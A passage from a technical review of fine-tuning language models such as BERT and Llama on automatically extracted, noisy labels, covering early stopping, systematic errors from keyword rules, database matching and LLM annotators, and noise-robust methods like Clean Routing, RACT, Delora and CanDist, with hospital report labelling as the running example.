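where η is the learning rate and σ_r measures the strength of the weakest shared direction that a rank-r adapter can use. Before t*/2, training mostly improves the model on correctly labelled examples, and after 2t* it mostly fits the wrong labels. Raising the share of wrong labels from 20 to 40 per cent lowers log(1/ε) from 1.61 to 0.92, so memorising should start about 43 per cent sooner.

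The formula predicts the wrong effect of rank. Each additional direction is weaker than the last, so σ_r falls as the rank rises, and the formula puts t* later. But Steele writes that higher ranks memorise sooner, and observed this on AG News. The derivation also assumes that the model stays close to its starting point throughout training. The formula therefore can't be used to decide when to stop training.

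There is better evidence that models learn the correct pattern before they memorise wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models were trained on sums, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000 they nearly always gave the correct answer even to the sums whose training answers were wrong, and only later did they memorise the wrong answers. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) found the same order in small networks trained with random wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth pass through the training data, and the networks began to memorise around the tenth to twelfth.

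This is the reason for early stopping, in which the engineer scores the model on validation data at least once per pass and keeps the version that scored best. Zhu and colleagues measured the benefit on fully tuned BERT models, with validation labels as unreliable as the training labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled test data.

| Training data | Wrong labels | Trained on correct labels | Early stopping | Trained until the loss levelled off |
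|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, random flips | 40% | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AG News, random flips | 70% | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| Yoruba headlines, keyword rules | 33% | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| Hausa headlines, keyword rules | 50% | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

On AG News with 40 per cent flips, early stopping recovered about eight of the ten points that the wrong labels had cost. Validation data with random errors served almost as well as correct data, and the choice between them changed the score by only 0.1 points on average. Random errors compress the differences between models but usually leave their order intact. In a yes-or-no task with a share ε of the validation labels flipped, a model with true accuracy a appears to have an accuracy of

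ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

When 40 per cent of validation labels are flipped, an improvement in true accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent appears as a rise from 56 to 57 per cent. Zhu et al. could detect such small differences because they had 12,000 validation examples for AG News. With 60 validation reports, one percentage point is less than one report. A small hospital should therefore use some of its expert-labelled reports for validation, even if most of its training labels come from software.

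Early stopping doesn't help in every case. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on data in which a fifth of the pictures were cars randomly labelled cat or dog. Small networks got worse as they memorised the car labels, but large, deep ones did best after memorising all of them, so stopping those early gained nothing. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic, trained on the whole training set at every step, memorised the wrong answers before they fitted the correct ones, reversing the usual order. However, both experiments differ greatly from tuning a pretrained language model on text in small batches. BERT did get much worse with long training in experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues.

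If a group has too few labels to hold any back for validation, *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) offers a method called Label Wave. Its developers observed that a model forgets much of what it has learned about the training data when it starts to fit wrong labels, and they use this forgetting to choose when to stop training.

### Errors that follow a rule

The last two rows of the table are closer to what a hospital gets from automatic labelling. The headlines come from news sites in Yoruba and Hausa, two African languages, and software sorted them into topics by keyword. Any headline with the name of an African country or capital, for example, got the label "Africa". Zhu and colleagues also had human labels for the same headlines, so they could measure how often the keyword rules were wrong.

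On the Hausa headlines, a multilingual BERT scored 83.6 per cent after training on the human labels and 47.0 after training on the keyword labels, with or without early stopping. Using human-checked validation labels to decide when to stop changed the result by only about one point on average. On AG News, BERT still scored 85.5 per cent with 70 per cent random errors. The two experiments differ in dataset size as well as type of error, with 2,045 Hausa training headlines and 108,000 AG News items. But the small dataset alone can't explain the low Hausa score, because the model reached 83.6 per cent when trained on the same 2,045 headlines with correct labels.

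To find the cause, the researchers examined the loss on each training example when early stopping ended the run. On AG News with 70 per cent random label flips, a randomly chosen wrongly labelled example had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one more than 90 per cent of the time. BERT had learned the correct pattern but not yet the errors. With keyword labels, the losses overlapped much more, so BERT was learning right and wrong labels at about the same speed. For entity recognition, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites similar evidence from the NoiseBench collection, where real errors were much harder to handle than simulated ones.

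Early stopping relies on errors being harder to learn than the correct pattern, but the errors a keyword rule makes are easy to learn. In the Hausa data, the rules often labelled political news as "Nigeria", and most headlines with that label were mislabelled. A model can learn to link "(–) Metastasis" with its wrong label in the first few passes, at any rank. Stopping earlier would then leave the mistake in place and reduce what the model learns from the correct labels.

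## What errors do automatically extracted labels contain, and which ones does the model learn?

Automatic labels contain many systematic errors, which differ by labelling method. Keyword rules often miss negation and uncertainty, database matching misses names that the database lacks, and a language model's errors change with its prompt. A fine-tuned model learns many of these errors, but it can avoid some if most labels on similar texts are correct.

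### Keyword and negation rules

In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe a labeller for chest X-ray reports. It first searches the report's summary for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled for 14 findings. It then classifies each mention by applying rules for uncertain wording, then rules for denials, then more rules for uncertainty, and it counts any mention that matches no rule as positive. Finally, it labels the report positive for a finding if any mention is positive, and uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain.

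The labeller can fail at every step. If its phrase list lacks a wording, it misses the mention. Smit and colleagues found that it gave no label for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, to a report containing "mildly enlarged heart". If no rule recognises a negation, the labeller marks the finding positive by default, so it labelled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" positive for fracture.

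The order of the rules matters for doubtful findings. A rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would mark pneumothorax as absent in "cannot exclude pneumothorax", although the radiologist means it may be present. Irvin and colleagues avoid this by checking for "cannot exclude" first.

CheXpert compared its labeller with NegBio, the older one used to label ChestXray14, on 1,000 reports labelled by two radiologists. At recognising uncertain wording about pneumonia, NegBio had an F1 of 0.25 and the new labeller 0.82. This matters a lot for pneumonia because the new labeller marked it as uncertain in 15,658 X-ray studies and as present in only 4,576. The comparison probably favours the new labeller somewhat, since its designers developed it on reports from the same hospital.

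The same rules can work well for one finding and badly for another. In *PromptRad*, Lin, Lo and colleagues (2026) ran the rule-based labeller NegBio on 325 liver scan reports that two senior radiologists had labelled. Its micro-F1 was 0.79 overall, but its F1 was 0.96 for fatty liver and only 0.28 for metastasis. It marked cirrhosis as present in "No imaging evidence of cirrhosis of liver" and metastasis as present in "R/O metastasis", where R/O stands for "rule out". NegBio uses a sentence's grammar to work out which findings a negation applies to, so it often failed on fragments such as "No liver cirrhosis".

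A simpler program that searched only for the name of each finding scored 0.98 for hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. It scored zero for fatty liver because it searched for the formal name, steatosis, which the reports don't use.

In materials science, extraction rules look for patterns such as "(material) has a (property) of (value) (unit)". According to Sundaram and colleagues, most of the records extracted this way are correct, but the rules are brittle. They also can't resolve terms that a paper leaves ambiguous, such as "strength", which may mean yield, ultimate or compressive strength. A rule that always records one of these will often assign the wrong type.

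### Matching text against a database

Distant supervision labels text by looking up its words in an existing database. If a list of chemicals contains "lead", the software may mark the verb in "these results lead to a new question" as a metal. It also misses every chemical that isn't on the list. The software can mislabel relationships too. If a database lists a rash as a side effect of a drug, the software may label every sentence that names both as evidence of the side effect, even one reporting that no patient developed a rash.

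Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, counted the errors in automatic labels by comparing them with human labels. In BC5CDR, a biomedical collection with marked chemicals and diseases, 90 per cent of the errors from database matching were missed mentions. The share was 66 per cent in a set of news sentences and 35 per cent in Wikigold, which consists of Wikipedia text. Another 37 per cent of the Wikigold errors were invented mentions.

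### Following cross-reference tables

Some specialised fields have official tables that translate the codes of one catalogue into those of another, and software can chain these tables together to produce labels. In computer security, for example, a program can link CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, to ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use. The program looks up a flaw's general class of weakness, then all the attack patterns listed for that class, and then all the techniques listed for those patterns.

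Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, examined the techniques a program had assigned to 39,156 software flaws. The program gave at least one technique to 88 per cent of the flaws, with a median of 8 per labelled flaw, and gave 20 or more to 7,381 of them. One technique, placing a malicious program where the operating system will find it before the genuine one, appeared on 53 per cent of the labelled flaws. It can't plausibly be relevant to half of all software flaws.

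One of the entries is a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website. The tables link its weakness class to 48 attack patterns, and link those patterns to techniques for disguising files and hijacking the launch of programs, which are unrelated to the flaw. Each link may be right for some flaw in the class, but the error comes from applying all of the links to every flaw.

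A model could easily learn these errors, because a flaw's description usually reveals its class and the class alone determines the labels. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore trained on 1,207 expert-labelled flaws instead of these labels, so their study doesn't measure how much training on the tables' output would have harmed the model.

### Language models as annotators

Merdjanovska and colleagues also had two large open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, mark names in four collections, using several prompts. On the news sentences, the mix of GPT-OSS's errors changed with the prompt. With a basic prompt, 43 per cent of its errors were invented mentions. With a prompt refined by software, half were wrong types, such as marking a football club named after its city as a place. With a longer, more detailed prompt, no type of error made up more than 29 per cent. On the biomedical texts, missed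 mentions were the most common error with every prompt.

Language models didn't always label better than databases. On BC5CDR, labels from database matching had an F1 of 79.0 out of 100, and the best language-model labels scored 74.1. On the news sentences, the database labels scored 67.8 and the language-model labels 85.0. These results don't show how well either method will work on a particular hospital's reports, so an expert needs to check a sample.

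A language model can also recognise the right finding but mark the wrong words. *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports Through Fine-tuning Lightweight LLM* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a report that mentions a "left PICC line in superior vena cava", a catheter whose tip lies in a large vein near the heart. The tuned model marked "left PICC", while the radiologist marked "PICC line in superior vena cava". Such boundary errors matter if a database records the catheter's position, but not if it records only that the patient has one.

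### One hundred wrong labels among 1,000 reports

Suppose a hospital wants to flag every report in which pneumonia is present or possible, and has 1,000 training reports. The radiologist wrote "consistent with pneumonia" in 300, "no evidence of pneumonia" in 600, and "cannot exclude pneumonia" in 100. The first and last groups should have the label "flag". Now suppose 100 of the labels are wrong.

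If the errors fall at random, they affect about 30, 60 and 10 reports in the three groups, so most labels in each group are still correct. If the errors come from a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial, all 100 fall on the reports that say "cannot exclude pneumonia", and the model learns never to flag them.

| | Errors at random | All errors on "cannot exclude" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in the training set | 900 | 900 |
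| Correct answers on new reports | 100% | 90% |
| Share of reports needing a flag that get one | 100% | 75% |
| Agreement with new labels from the same source | 90% | 100% |
| Lowest average penalty in training | 0.33 | 0 |

This kind of error is hard to notice without expert labels. In the last two rows, the worse model has the lower penalty and agrees perfectly with its labeller.

A rule may also mislabel only some of the doubtful reports. Suppose 70 of the 100 contain "cannot exclude", 30 contain "cannot be entirely excluded", and the rule recognises only the first phrase. If the model treats the two phrases as equivalent, it flags both, because 70 per cent of their labels are right. If training continues until the model tells the phrases apart, it learns the wrong label for the second. Whether a model learns an error therefore depends partly on how finely it distinguishes between similar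 texts.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, two Intel researchers tested how the pattern of label errors affects accuracy. They tuned all the parameters of ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT, on 2,818 short messages paired with questions such as which department should handle a request. A language model had written and labelled the messages. The researchers then replaced some of the labels, either with a random wrong option or always with the wrong option that well-trained models were most likely to choose. The table shows the accuracy lost on 1,065 test messages whose labels they did not change.

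| Share of training labels replaced | Random wrong option | Most tempting wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | – |
| 20% | 3.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 40% | 8.7 points | – |

Tempting errors in 20 per cent of labels did nearly as much harm as random errors in 40 per cent. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by four to one overall, but the wrong labels all supported the same rival answer instead of being spread over as many as eleven. In a small group of similar messages, labels for that rival can outnumber the correct ones by chance, and when a message is ambiguous, a few of them can be enough to make the model choose the wrong answer.

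The researchers ran each noisy setting only once. They also used the test messages to find the most tempting options, which may exaggerate the difference. These errors were milder than those of a keyword rule because they fell on randomly chosen messages.

### How many of the teacher's errors reach the student?

Merdjanovska and colleagues mainly aimed to develop a loss function that discounts suspect labels, but they also measured the results of ordinary training. They trained encoders without LoRA, the larger of which was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. On OntoNotes, a collection with 18 types of name, XLM-RoBERTa scored an F1 of 65.5 after training on language-model labels and 82.0 after training on correct ones. Prompting the language model to label the test sentences directly gave 66.2, about the same as XLM-RoBERTa trained on its labels. On the other three collections,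 XLM-RoBERTa trained on language-model labels scored within about 3 points of prompting and 9 to 14 points below the same model trained on correct labels.

This held on the news sentences for labels of very different quality. The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa on 4,879 sentences with labels from various sources and tested it on carefully corrected labels.

| Source of the training labels | F1 of the labels | Most common error (share of all errors) | F1 of the tuned model |
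|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels | 100 | – | 94.8 |
| Original expert labels | 94.3 | Wrong type (73%) | 90.2 |
| GPT-OSS, detailed prompt | 85.0 | Wrong type (29%) | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS, refined prompt | 80.5 | Wrong type (50%) | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS, basic prompt | 75.1 | Invented mention (43%) | 71.6 |
| Database matching | 67.8 | Missed mention (66%) | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.4 | Invented mention (47%) | 57.6 |

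The tuned model's score stayed within about 5 points of that of its labels, and was clearly higher only with the worst set. If random errors had caused the gaps, the model should have scored much higher than its labels, as BERT did on news topics in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Even the original expert labels, about 6 per cent of which were wrong, lowered the model's score by more than 4 points.

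Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the student's mistakes on the test sentences with those of the prompted language model to see which errors the student had learned. The language model had also missed 79 per cent of the mentions that the student missed. The overlap was 81 per cent for wrong boundaries, 63 per cent for invented mentions and 55 per cent for wrong types. Missed mentions may transfer so well because most words in a text aren't names, so an unlabelled name looks like any other word.

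These percentages overstate how much the student learned from the language model, because two models can fail on the same difficult sentence independently. A better test would also compare the language model's mistakes with those of a student trained on correct labels. On OntoNotes, such a student still scored 18 points below a perfect F1, while the student trained on language-model labels scored 34.5 points below, so roughly half of the second student's shortfall would have occurred even with correct labels.

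Wei and colleagues found a case where a model's errors clearly reflect the judgement of the model that labelled its training data. They used GPT-4o to mark every phrase in 9,000 X-ray reports that corresponded to a diagnosis code, then trained Llama 3.1-8B on the result with LoRA. On 100 reports labelled by radiologists, Llama missed "diffuse" or "patchy" pulmonary opacities seven times. GPT-4o missed them too, and when the researchers asked why, the explanation it generated was that the phrase describes an image and doesn't correspond to a specific code. That reading is defensible, but the radiologists had marked the phrase. Overall, Llama scored an F1 of 0.91 on this task and GPT-4o scored 0.93.

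### How a student can beat its teacher

In a second task, Wei and colleagues trained Llama to identify which of 13 findings a chest X-ray report mentions. The training labels came from NegBio and were much worse, but Llama did better than NegBio. The researchers used LoRA at rank 8 on the query and value matrices, and mixed the NegBio reports with twice as many from the GPT-4o task. A radiologist and a second expert labelled 100 test reports. They agreed well with each other (κ = 0.88) but only moderately with NegBio (κ of 0.52 and 0.53). The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall.

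| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False findings per 100 true ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 76 |
| Llama, 3,000 NegBio reports | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 44 |
| Llama, 4,500 NegBio reports | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 27 |
| NegBio | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 18 |

The untuned model already found more of the true findings than NegBio did, because it had learned many ways of describing an illness in pretraining. However, it also listed 76 false findings for every 100 true ones. Training on NegBio's labels taught it to list fewer, at first without lowering its recall. With 4,500 reports, its precision kept rising but its recall fell from 0.72 to 0.59, so its output was becoming more like NegBio's. The researchers describe this as overfitting to NegBio's labels. The same thing happened when they trained on NegBio-labelled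 reports alone, where F1 peaked at 0.66 with 5,000 reports and fell to 0.62 with 10,000.

The student's advantage was therefore temporary, and the evidence for it is weak. A lead of 0.04 on 100 reports, from single runs, could be partly chance. The researchers also compared training set sizes on the test reports themselves, which favours the student. For each 100 true findings, the student found 21 more than NegBio but also added 33 more false ones, so it isn't better for every purpose.

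Smit and colleagues had found a smaller gain with full fine-tuning. They trained BERT on about 162,000 reports labelled by the CheXpert labeller and tested it on 687 radiologist-labelled reports from another hospital. BERT's average F1 was 0.755 and the labeller's was 0.743, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. BERT got eight more of the 9,618 labels right than the labeller did. It did better on findings that were ruled out or uncertain, but worse on findings that were present.

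Their examples fit the explanation that a student model corrects errors on wordings that resemble others with correct labels. BERT correctly labelled "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain, although the phrase matched none of the labeller's rules, and it handled the misspelling "cariomegaly" correctly. But it repeated the labeller's error on "interval removal of PICC lines", where both labelled the lines as still present. If the labeller nearly always ignores the word "removal", BERT has few, if any, similar reports with correct labels to learn from. BERT also made a new error when it labelled "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" as uncertain because of the "and/or".

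BERT learned to reproduce the rules' labels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.977 against those labels on reports held out of training.

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, found that test labels from the teacher model can also hide an improvement. They trained three small models on 2,000 reports with GPT-4o labels, this time without LoRA in the first stage, and then trained them further with rewards for correct answers. Measured against radiologists' labels, the second stage raised the F1 score in eight of nine comparisons. Measured against GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 test reports, the gain was smaller, and Llama's score fell slightly, from 0.809 to 0.804. The researchers think this is probably because the test labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels.

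## Can training find wrong labels and discount them?

A student model mostly corrects its teacher's errors where most labels on similar texts are right. Researchers have tried to improve on this with training procedures that look for suspect labels and ignore them, give them less weight or replace them. These methods can find randomly flipped labels well in training sets of several thousand examples. On errors that software actually made, they usually gain only a few points, and the larger gains depend on a second opinion from a stronger model.

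### Treating a high loss as a warning sign

Models usually learn the common pattern before they memorise errors, so examples with wrong labels tend to have a high loss early in training. Many methods use this to filter the data. After a few passes through the data, they fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all the training examples, one for the low losses and one for the high ones. They then calculate how likely each example is to belong to the low-loss group, and treat that as the probability that its label is right.

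Suppose 600 of 1,000 reports form a group with losses around 0.3 (standard deviation 0.2), and the other 400 form a group with losses around 1.5 (standard deviation 0.5). A report with a loss of 0.5 has a 0.94 probability of belonging to the low-loss group, while a report with a loss of 0.8 has a 0.31 probability.

The filter goes wrong when a correct label is hard to learn. Suppose 100 reports say "cannot exclude pneumonia", and a rule has mislabelled 60 of them while an expert labelled the other 40 correctly. A model that treats all 100 alike will learn to give the wrong label a probability of 0.6. The loss is then 0.51 on the wrong labels and 0.92 on the correct ones, so the filter flags the expert's labels as the likely errors.

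The mistake also reinforces itself, because the filter uses losses from the model in training, and the examples it keeps shape that model's next losses. If the filter discounts the expert's 40 labels, the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, and the filter is even more likely to discount those labels in the next pass. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, call this a vicious cycle.

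They also tested such a filter with Llama-3.1-8B on Trec, a set of questions sorted into six types. With 40 per cent of the labels randomly flipped, 60.2 per cent of the labels it kept were correct, about what random selection would give. But when Zhu and colleagues tuned BERT on AG News, the loss separated wrong labels from correct ones well. Timing may explain the difference, because wrong and correct labels stop differing in loss once a model has memorised the errors.

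### Clean Routing: switching adapters off for suspect examples

Kim and colleagues use the loss filter to decide how much each example may change the adapters. Their method, Clean Routing, works as follows:

1. Train the adapters normally for a few passes.
2. Before each later pass, fit the two curves to the latest losses and give every example a probability p that its label is right.
3. For each example and each layer, decide at random whether to use that layer's adapter. The chance of using it is γp, where γ is a ceiling between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses.
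4. Where the adapter is off, send the example through the fixed pretrained weights alone, so that its label can't change that adapter.
5. Add a penalty when the model's answers drift away from the average of its own earlier answers.

With γ at 1 and twelve layers, training on the report with p = 0.94 would update about eleven adapters in each pass, and training on the one with p = 0.31 would update about four. The ceiling γ limits how much the method relies on the filter, because some wrong labels also have a low loss.

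The table shows the effect on LoRA with BERT-base, as test accuracy in per cent. The best pass was again chosen on the test set.

| Wrong labels in the training set | Plain: best pass | Plain: last passes | Clean Routing: best pass | Clean Routing: last passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 60%, random | 48.2 | 46.1 | 50.0 | 48.9 |
| SST-5, 60%, on ambiguous sentences | 44.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 | 44.8 |
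| BANKING77, 60%, random | 81.9 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| BANKING77, 40%, always the same wrong class | 64.5 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 68.1 |

Clean Routing scored 53.3 on correct SST-5 labels and plain LoRA scored 53.6, so using Clean Routing on a clean dataset lowers the score only slightly. Adjusting for how suspect each example is also worked better than a hard cut-off. In a test with inserted layers and 60 per cent random errors, Clean Routing without the penalty in step 5 scored 48.6. The score was 44.2 when the researchers kept all suspect examples away from the adapters, and 40.5 when they switched adapters off without regard to suspicion.

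Engineers can run Clean Routing without knowing the error rate or having any correct labels, although correct validation data makes it easier to choose γ and the number of normal passes. Kim and colleagues tested it only on label errors they had introduced themselves. Yuan and colleagues later ran it with Llama-3.1-8B on the African headlines that software had labelled by keyword. It raised accuracy from 49.8 to 51.7 per cent on the 2,045 Hausa headlines and from 67.0 to 70.1 per cent on the 1,340 Yoruba ones.

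### RACT: comparing a high-rank with a low-rank adapter

An adapter with a higher rank memorises wrong labels sooner. Steele uses this in a method called Rank-Aware Curriculum Training, or RACT:

1. Train two adapters on the same data, one at a low rank (4) and one at a high rank (16).
2. For each training example, calculate d = loss(high rank) − loss(low rank).
3. Flag the label as wrong if d is at or below −τ, where τ is a threshold that the engineer chooses.
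4. If desired, train a new low-rank adapter on the remaining examples.

Suppose τ is 0.3 and two reports are both labelled "fracture absent". The label is right for the first report and wrong for the second.

| Report | High rank: probability of the label | Loss | Low rank: probability of the label | Loss | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of fracture" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
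| "Displaced fracture of the left radius" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 2.30 | −1.79 |

Both adapters fit the correct label, because many similar reports support it. Only the high-rank adapter has begun to memorise the wrong label, so RACT flags the second report.

Steele tested RACT with DistilBERT on AG News, with 30 per cent of the labels randomly flipped. RACT found 91.1 per cent of the flipped labels, and 91.1 per cent of the labels it flagged were wrong. In 1,000 training examples, it would flag about 300 labels, of which about 273 would be wrong. An expert who checked 300 labels at random would find about 90 wrong, so RACT could save a lot of checking time.

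However, removing the flagged examples didn't improve the tuned model. It leaves 700 examples, of which 27 (about 4 per cent) have wrong labels. Accuracy was 91.46 per cent after retraining, compared with 91.53 per cent for plain LoRA training on all the labels. LoRA evidently coped with this many random errors on a large dataset, so there was little to gain. On the IMDB film reviews, RACT scored 86.5 and plain training 88.0. The plain results come from one run each, so neither difference is reliable.

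Setting the threshold τ requires either some correct labels or a good guess at the error rate. On AG News, with τ at 0.1, 98 per cent of the flags were correct but they covered only 65 per cent of the errors. With τ at 0.5, they covered 96 per cent of the errors, and 82 per cent of the flags were correct. Error detection also depends on the ranks, with an F1 of 91.3 for ranks 4 and 16 but 75.3 for ranks 2 and 4.

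Steele tested only random flips, and RACT would probably miss systematic errors. If every report with "(–) Metastasis" were wrongly labelled "present", both adapters would learn the mistake quickly. If they gave that label probabilities of 0.97 and 0.96, d would be −0.01 and RACT would keep the label.

Small datasets are also a problem. Steele's justification rests on the capacity theorem, but 300 hospital reports are far too few to reach the theorem's limit. Even AG News has too few wrong labels to exceed that limit at rank 4. RACT therefore probably works because the two adapters memorise at different speeds. On 300 reports, both might memorise everything within a few passes, which would leave d close to zero for every label.

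### Delora: one adapter for correct labels and one for wrong ones

Yuan and colleagues try to escape the vicious cycle by separating the search for wrong labels from the training of the final model. Their method, Delora, attaches two LoRA adapters to the same model, a "clean" one meant to learn the correct labels and a "noisy" one meant to learn the wrong ones.

1. Ask GPT-4o to label every training example, and collect those on which it agrees with the existing label. Also make a set of surely or almost surely wrong labels by replacing existing ones at random.
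2. Train both adapters together. In pass t, penalise changes to the clean adapter with weight t^h₁ and changes to the noisy adapter with weight t^(−h₂), so that the clean one learns early and the noisy one late.
3. After two passes, also train the pair to tell the labels that GPT-4o confirmed from the randomly replaced ones.
4. Keep a label if its loss is lower under the clean adapter than under the noisy one.
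5. Ask GPT-4o to relabel the rejected examples, with some of the kept ones in its prompt.
6. Train a new model on both groups, with a loss function for the relabelled examples that tolerates some errors.

If h₁ and h₂ are both 1, the two penalties have equal weight in the first pass, and by the eighth the penalty on the clean adapter has 64 times the weight of the other. The noisy adapter's loss on each example serves as the threshold for that example, so nobody has to set one by hand.

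Delora's gains are the largest of any method here. With Llama-3.1-8B on the 4,952 Trec questions and 40 per cent of labels randomly wrong, plain LoRA scored 90.2 per cent and Delora 97.6, close to the 98.6 that LoRA reached on correct labels. On the keyword-labelled headlines, accuracy rose from 49.8 to 60.1 per cent for Hausa and from 67.0 to 78.6 for Yoruba, averaged over five seeds. The headline datasets are small and have real systematic errors, so they are the most relevant test for a hospital. Still, the Hausa score is far below the 83.6 per cent that a multilingual BERT reached after training on human labels.

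Much of the improvement depends on GPT-4o, which plain LoRA didn't use. On Trec with 40 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.0 per cent when Yuan and colleagues left out step 3, and to 94.3 per cent when they left out the relabelled examples. They didn't compare Delora with the obvious simpler alternative of training plain LoRA only on the labels that GPT-4o confirms.

Steele also tested Delora, using DistilBERT on AG News with 30 per cent random label errors. It scored 90.3 per cent, below plain training, though Steele had tuned its settings only a little. Yuan and colleagues chose the settings on validation data with correct labels, and found that the best values of h₁ and h₂ change with the error rate. A hospital would therefore need some expert labels to set Delora up. It would also have to send its reports to an outside company or run a strong open model itself.

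### Masking words by the kind of suspected error

In entity recognition, each word has its own label, and the errors differ in kind. A missed drug name and an invented one affect training differently, and most words carry the label "not a name". Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore designed a loss function that looks for one kind of error at a time:

1. For each word, compare the model's current answer with the supplied label. If they agree, count the word in the loss as usual.
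2. If they disagree in the way under suspicion, look at the model's confidence in its answer. Count the word if the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise leave it out.
3. Count every other disagreement as usual.
4. After the first few passes, and twice more during training, reset the threshold by fitting two curves to the confidence scores.

One version looks for missed names, where the label is "not a name" but the model predicts one. If a chemical list lacks warfarin, only "aspirin" is marked as a chemical in the sentence "The patient took aspirin and warfarin". A model that has learned what drug names look like may predict "chemical" for "warfarin", and the software may then leave that word out of the loss. Another version looks for wrongly labelled names, where the label marks a name but the model predicts a different type or none.

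As published, the rule in step 2 drops the disagreements in which the model is unsure and keeps penalising the confident ones. This seems backwards, because a confident disagreement looks more like a labelling error.

For each collection, Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the versions on three sets of labels from large language models. They trained DistilBERT without LoRA and scored it against human labels. The table gives the average F1.

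| Collection | Plain training | One mask for all disagreements | Mask for missed names | Mask for wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and diseases (BC5CDR) | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| News sentences | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The best version for each collection scored on average 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than plain training. For Wikigold, this was a narrower mask for invented names, which scored 63.5. But the researchers picked the best version using the test scores, which a user can't do. They recommend the mask for missed names as the default. Always using it would gain 1.1, 0.8 and 0.9 points on three collections and lose 0.2 on the news sentences.

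The wrong mask can lower scores. On the biomedical texts, where most errors were missed names, the mask for wrong names scored 0.8 points below plain training, and a single mask for all disagreements scored 5.2 points below. The researchers think a shared threshold fails because the model's confidence is distributed differently for names and ordinary words. Using both masks with separate thresholds also did badly, because together they removed too much of the training signal.

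To choose a mask, a user must know which kind of error is most common, which requires a small set of correct labels. A better way to locate the errors could improve results. When the researchers masked every word whose label they knew to be wrong, the model scored almost as well on the news sentences as one trained on correct labels.

### Letting the teacher give several answers

The teacher model can also indicate its uncertainty before training starts. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CanDist, a method that asks this large model for every label that might apply. On the Trec training questions, GPT-3.5 gave the correct label 71 per cent of the time when it had to choose one. When it could list several, it gave 1.7 on average, and the list included the correct label 89 per cent of the time.

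The student, RoBERTa-base, learns to choose between the candidates. Suppose the teacher lists pneumonia and oedema for a report. Training starts with a target of 0.5 for each. If the student then gives pneumonia a probability of 0.48, oedema 0.16 and other findings 0.36, the software drops the other findings and rescales the two candidates to sum to 1, so the next targets are 0.75 for pneumonia and 0.25 for oedema. The student is meant to learn from clear cases which candidate fits the unclear ones. If its top answer isn't on the teacher's list, the software sets the example aside, but if the student becomes very confident in that answer, the software uses it as the label.

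The table shows accuracy on human-labelled test data, in per cent. In the column for several candidates, GPT-3.5 listed all possible labels.

| Task | Student trained on one label each | Student trained on several candidates | Student trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (Trec) | 81.0 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| Diagnosis in medical abstracts | 63.5 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Role of each sentence in a medical abstract (RCT) | 67.7 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
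| Bank customers' intent | 72.4 | 76.0 | 93.3 |

CanDist needs no human labels and no estimate of the error rate. The errors in this test come from GPT-3.5, and many are probably systematic. CanDist helped on all four tasks, but on the medical sentences it closed only about a sixth of the gap to human labels. When the teacher confidently leaves out the right answer, the student has little to correct it with. Xia and colleagues also prove that a student can tolerate more errors if it learns from the teacher's two best answers instead of one. Their proof assumes that errors depend only on the true class, whereas a keyword rule's errors depend on the wording. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so a hospital with a better teacher would start from better labels and might gain less from the extra candidates.

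### Learning from trusted labels when to believe the teacher

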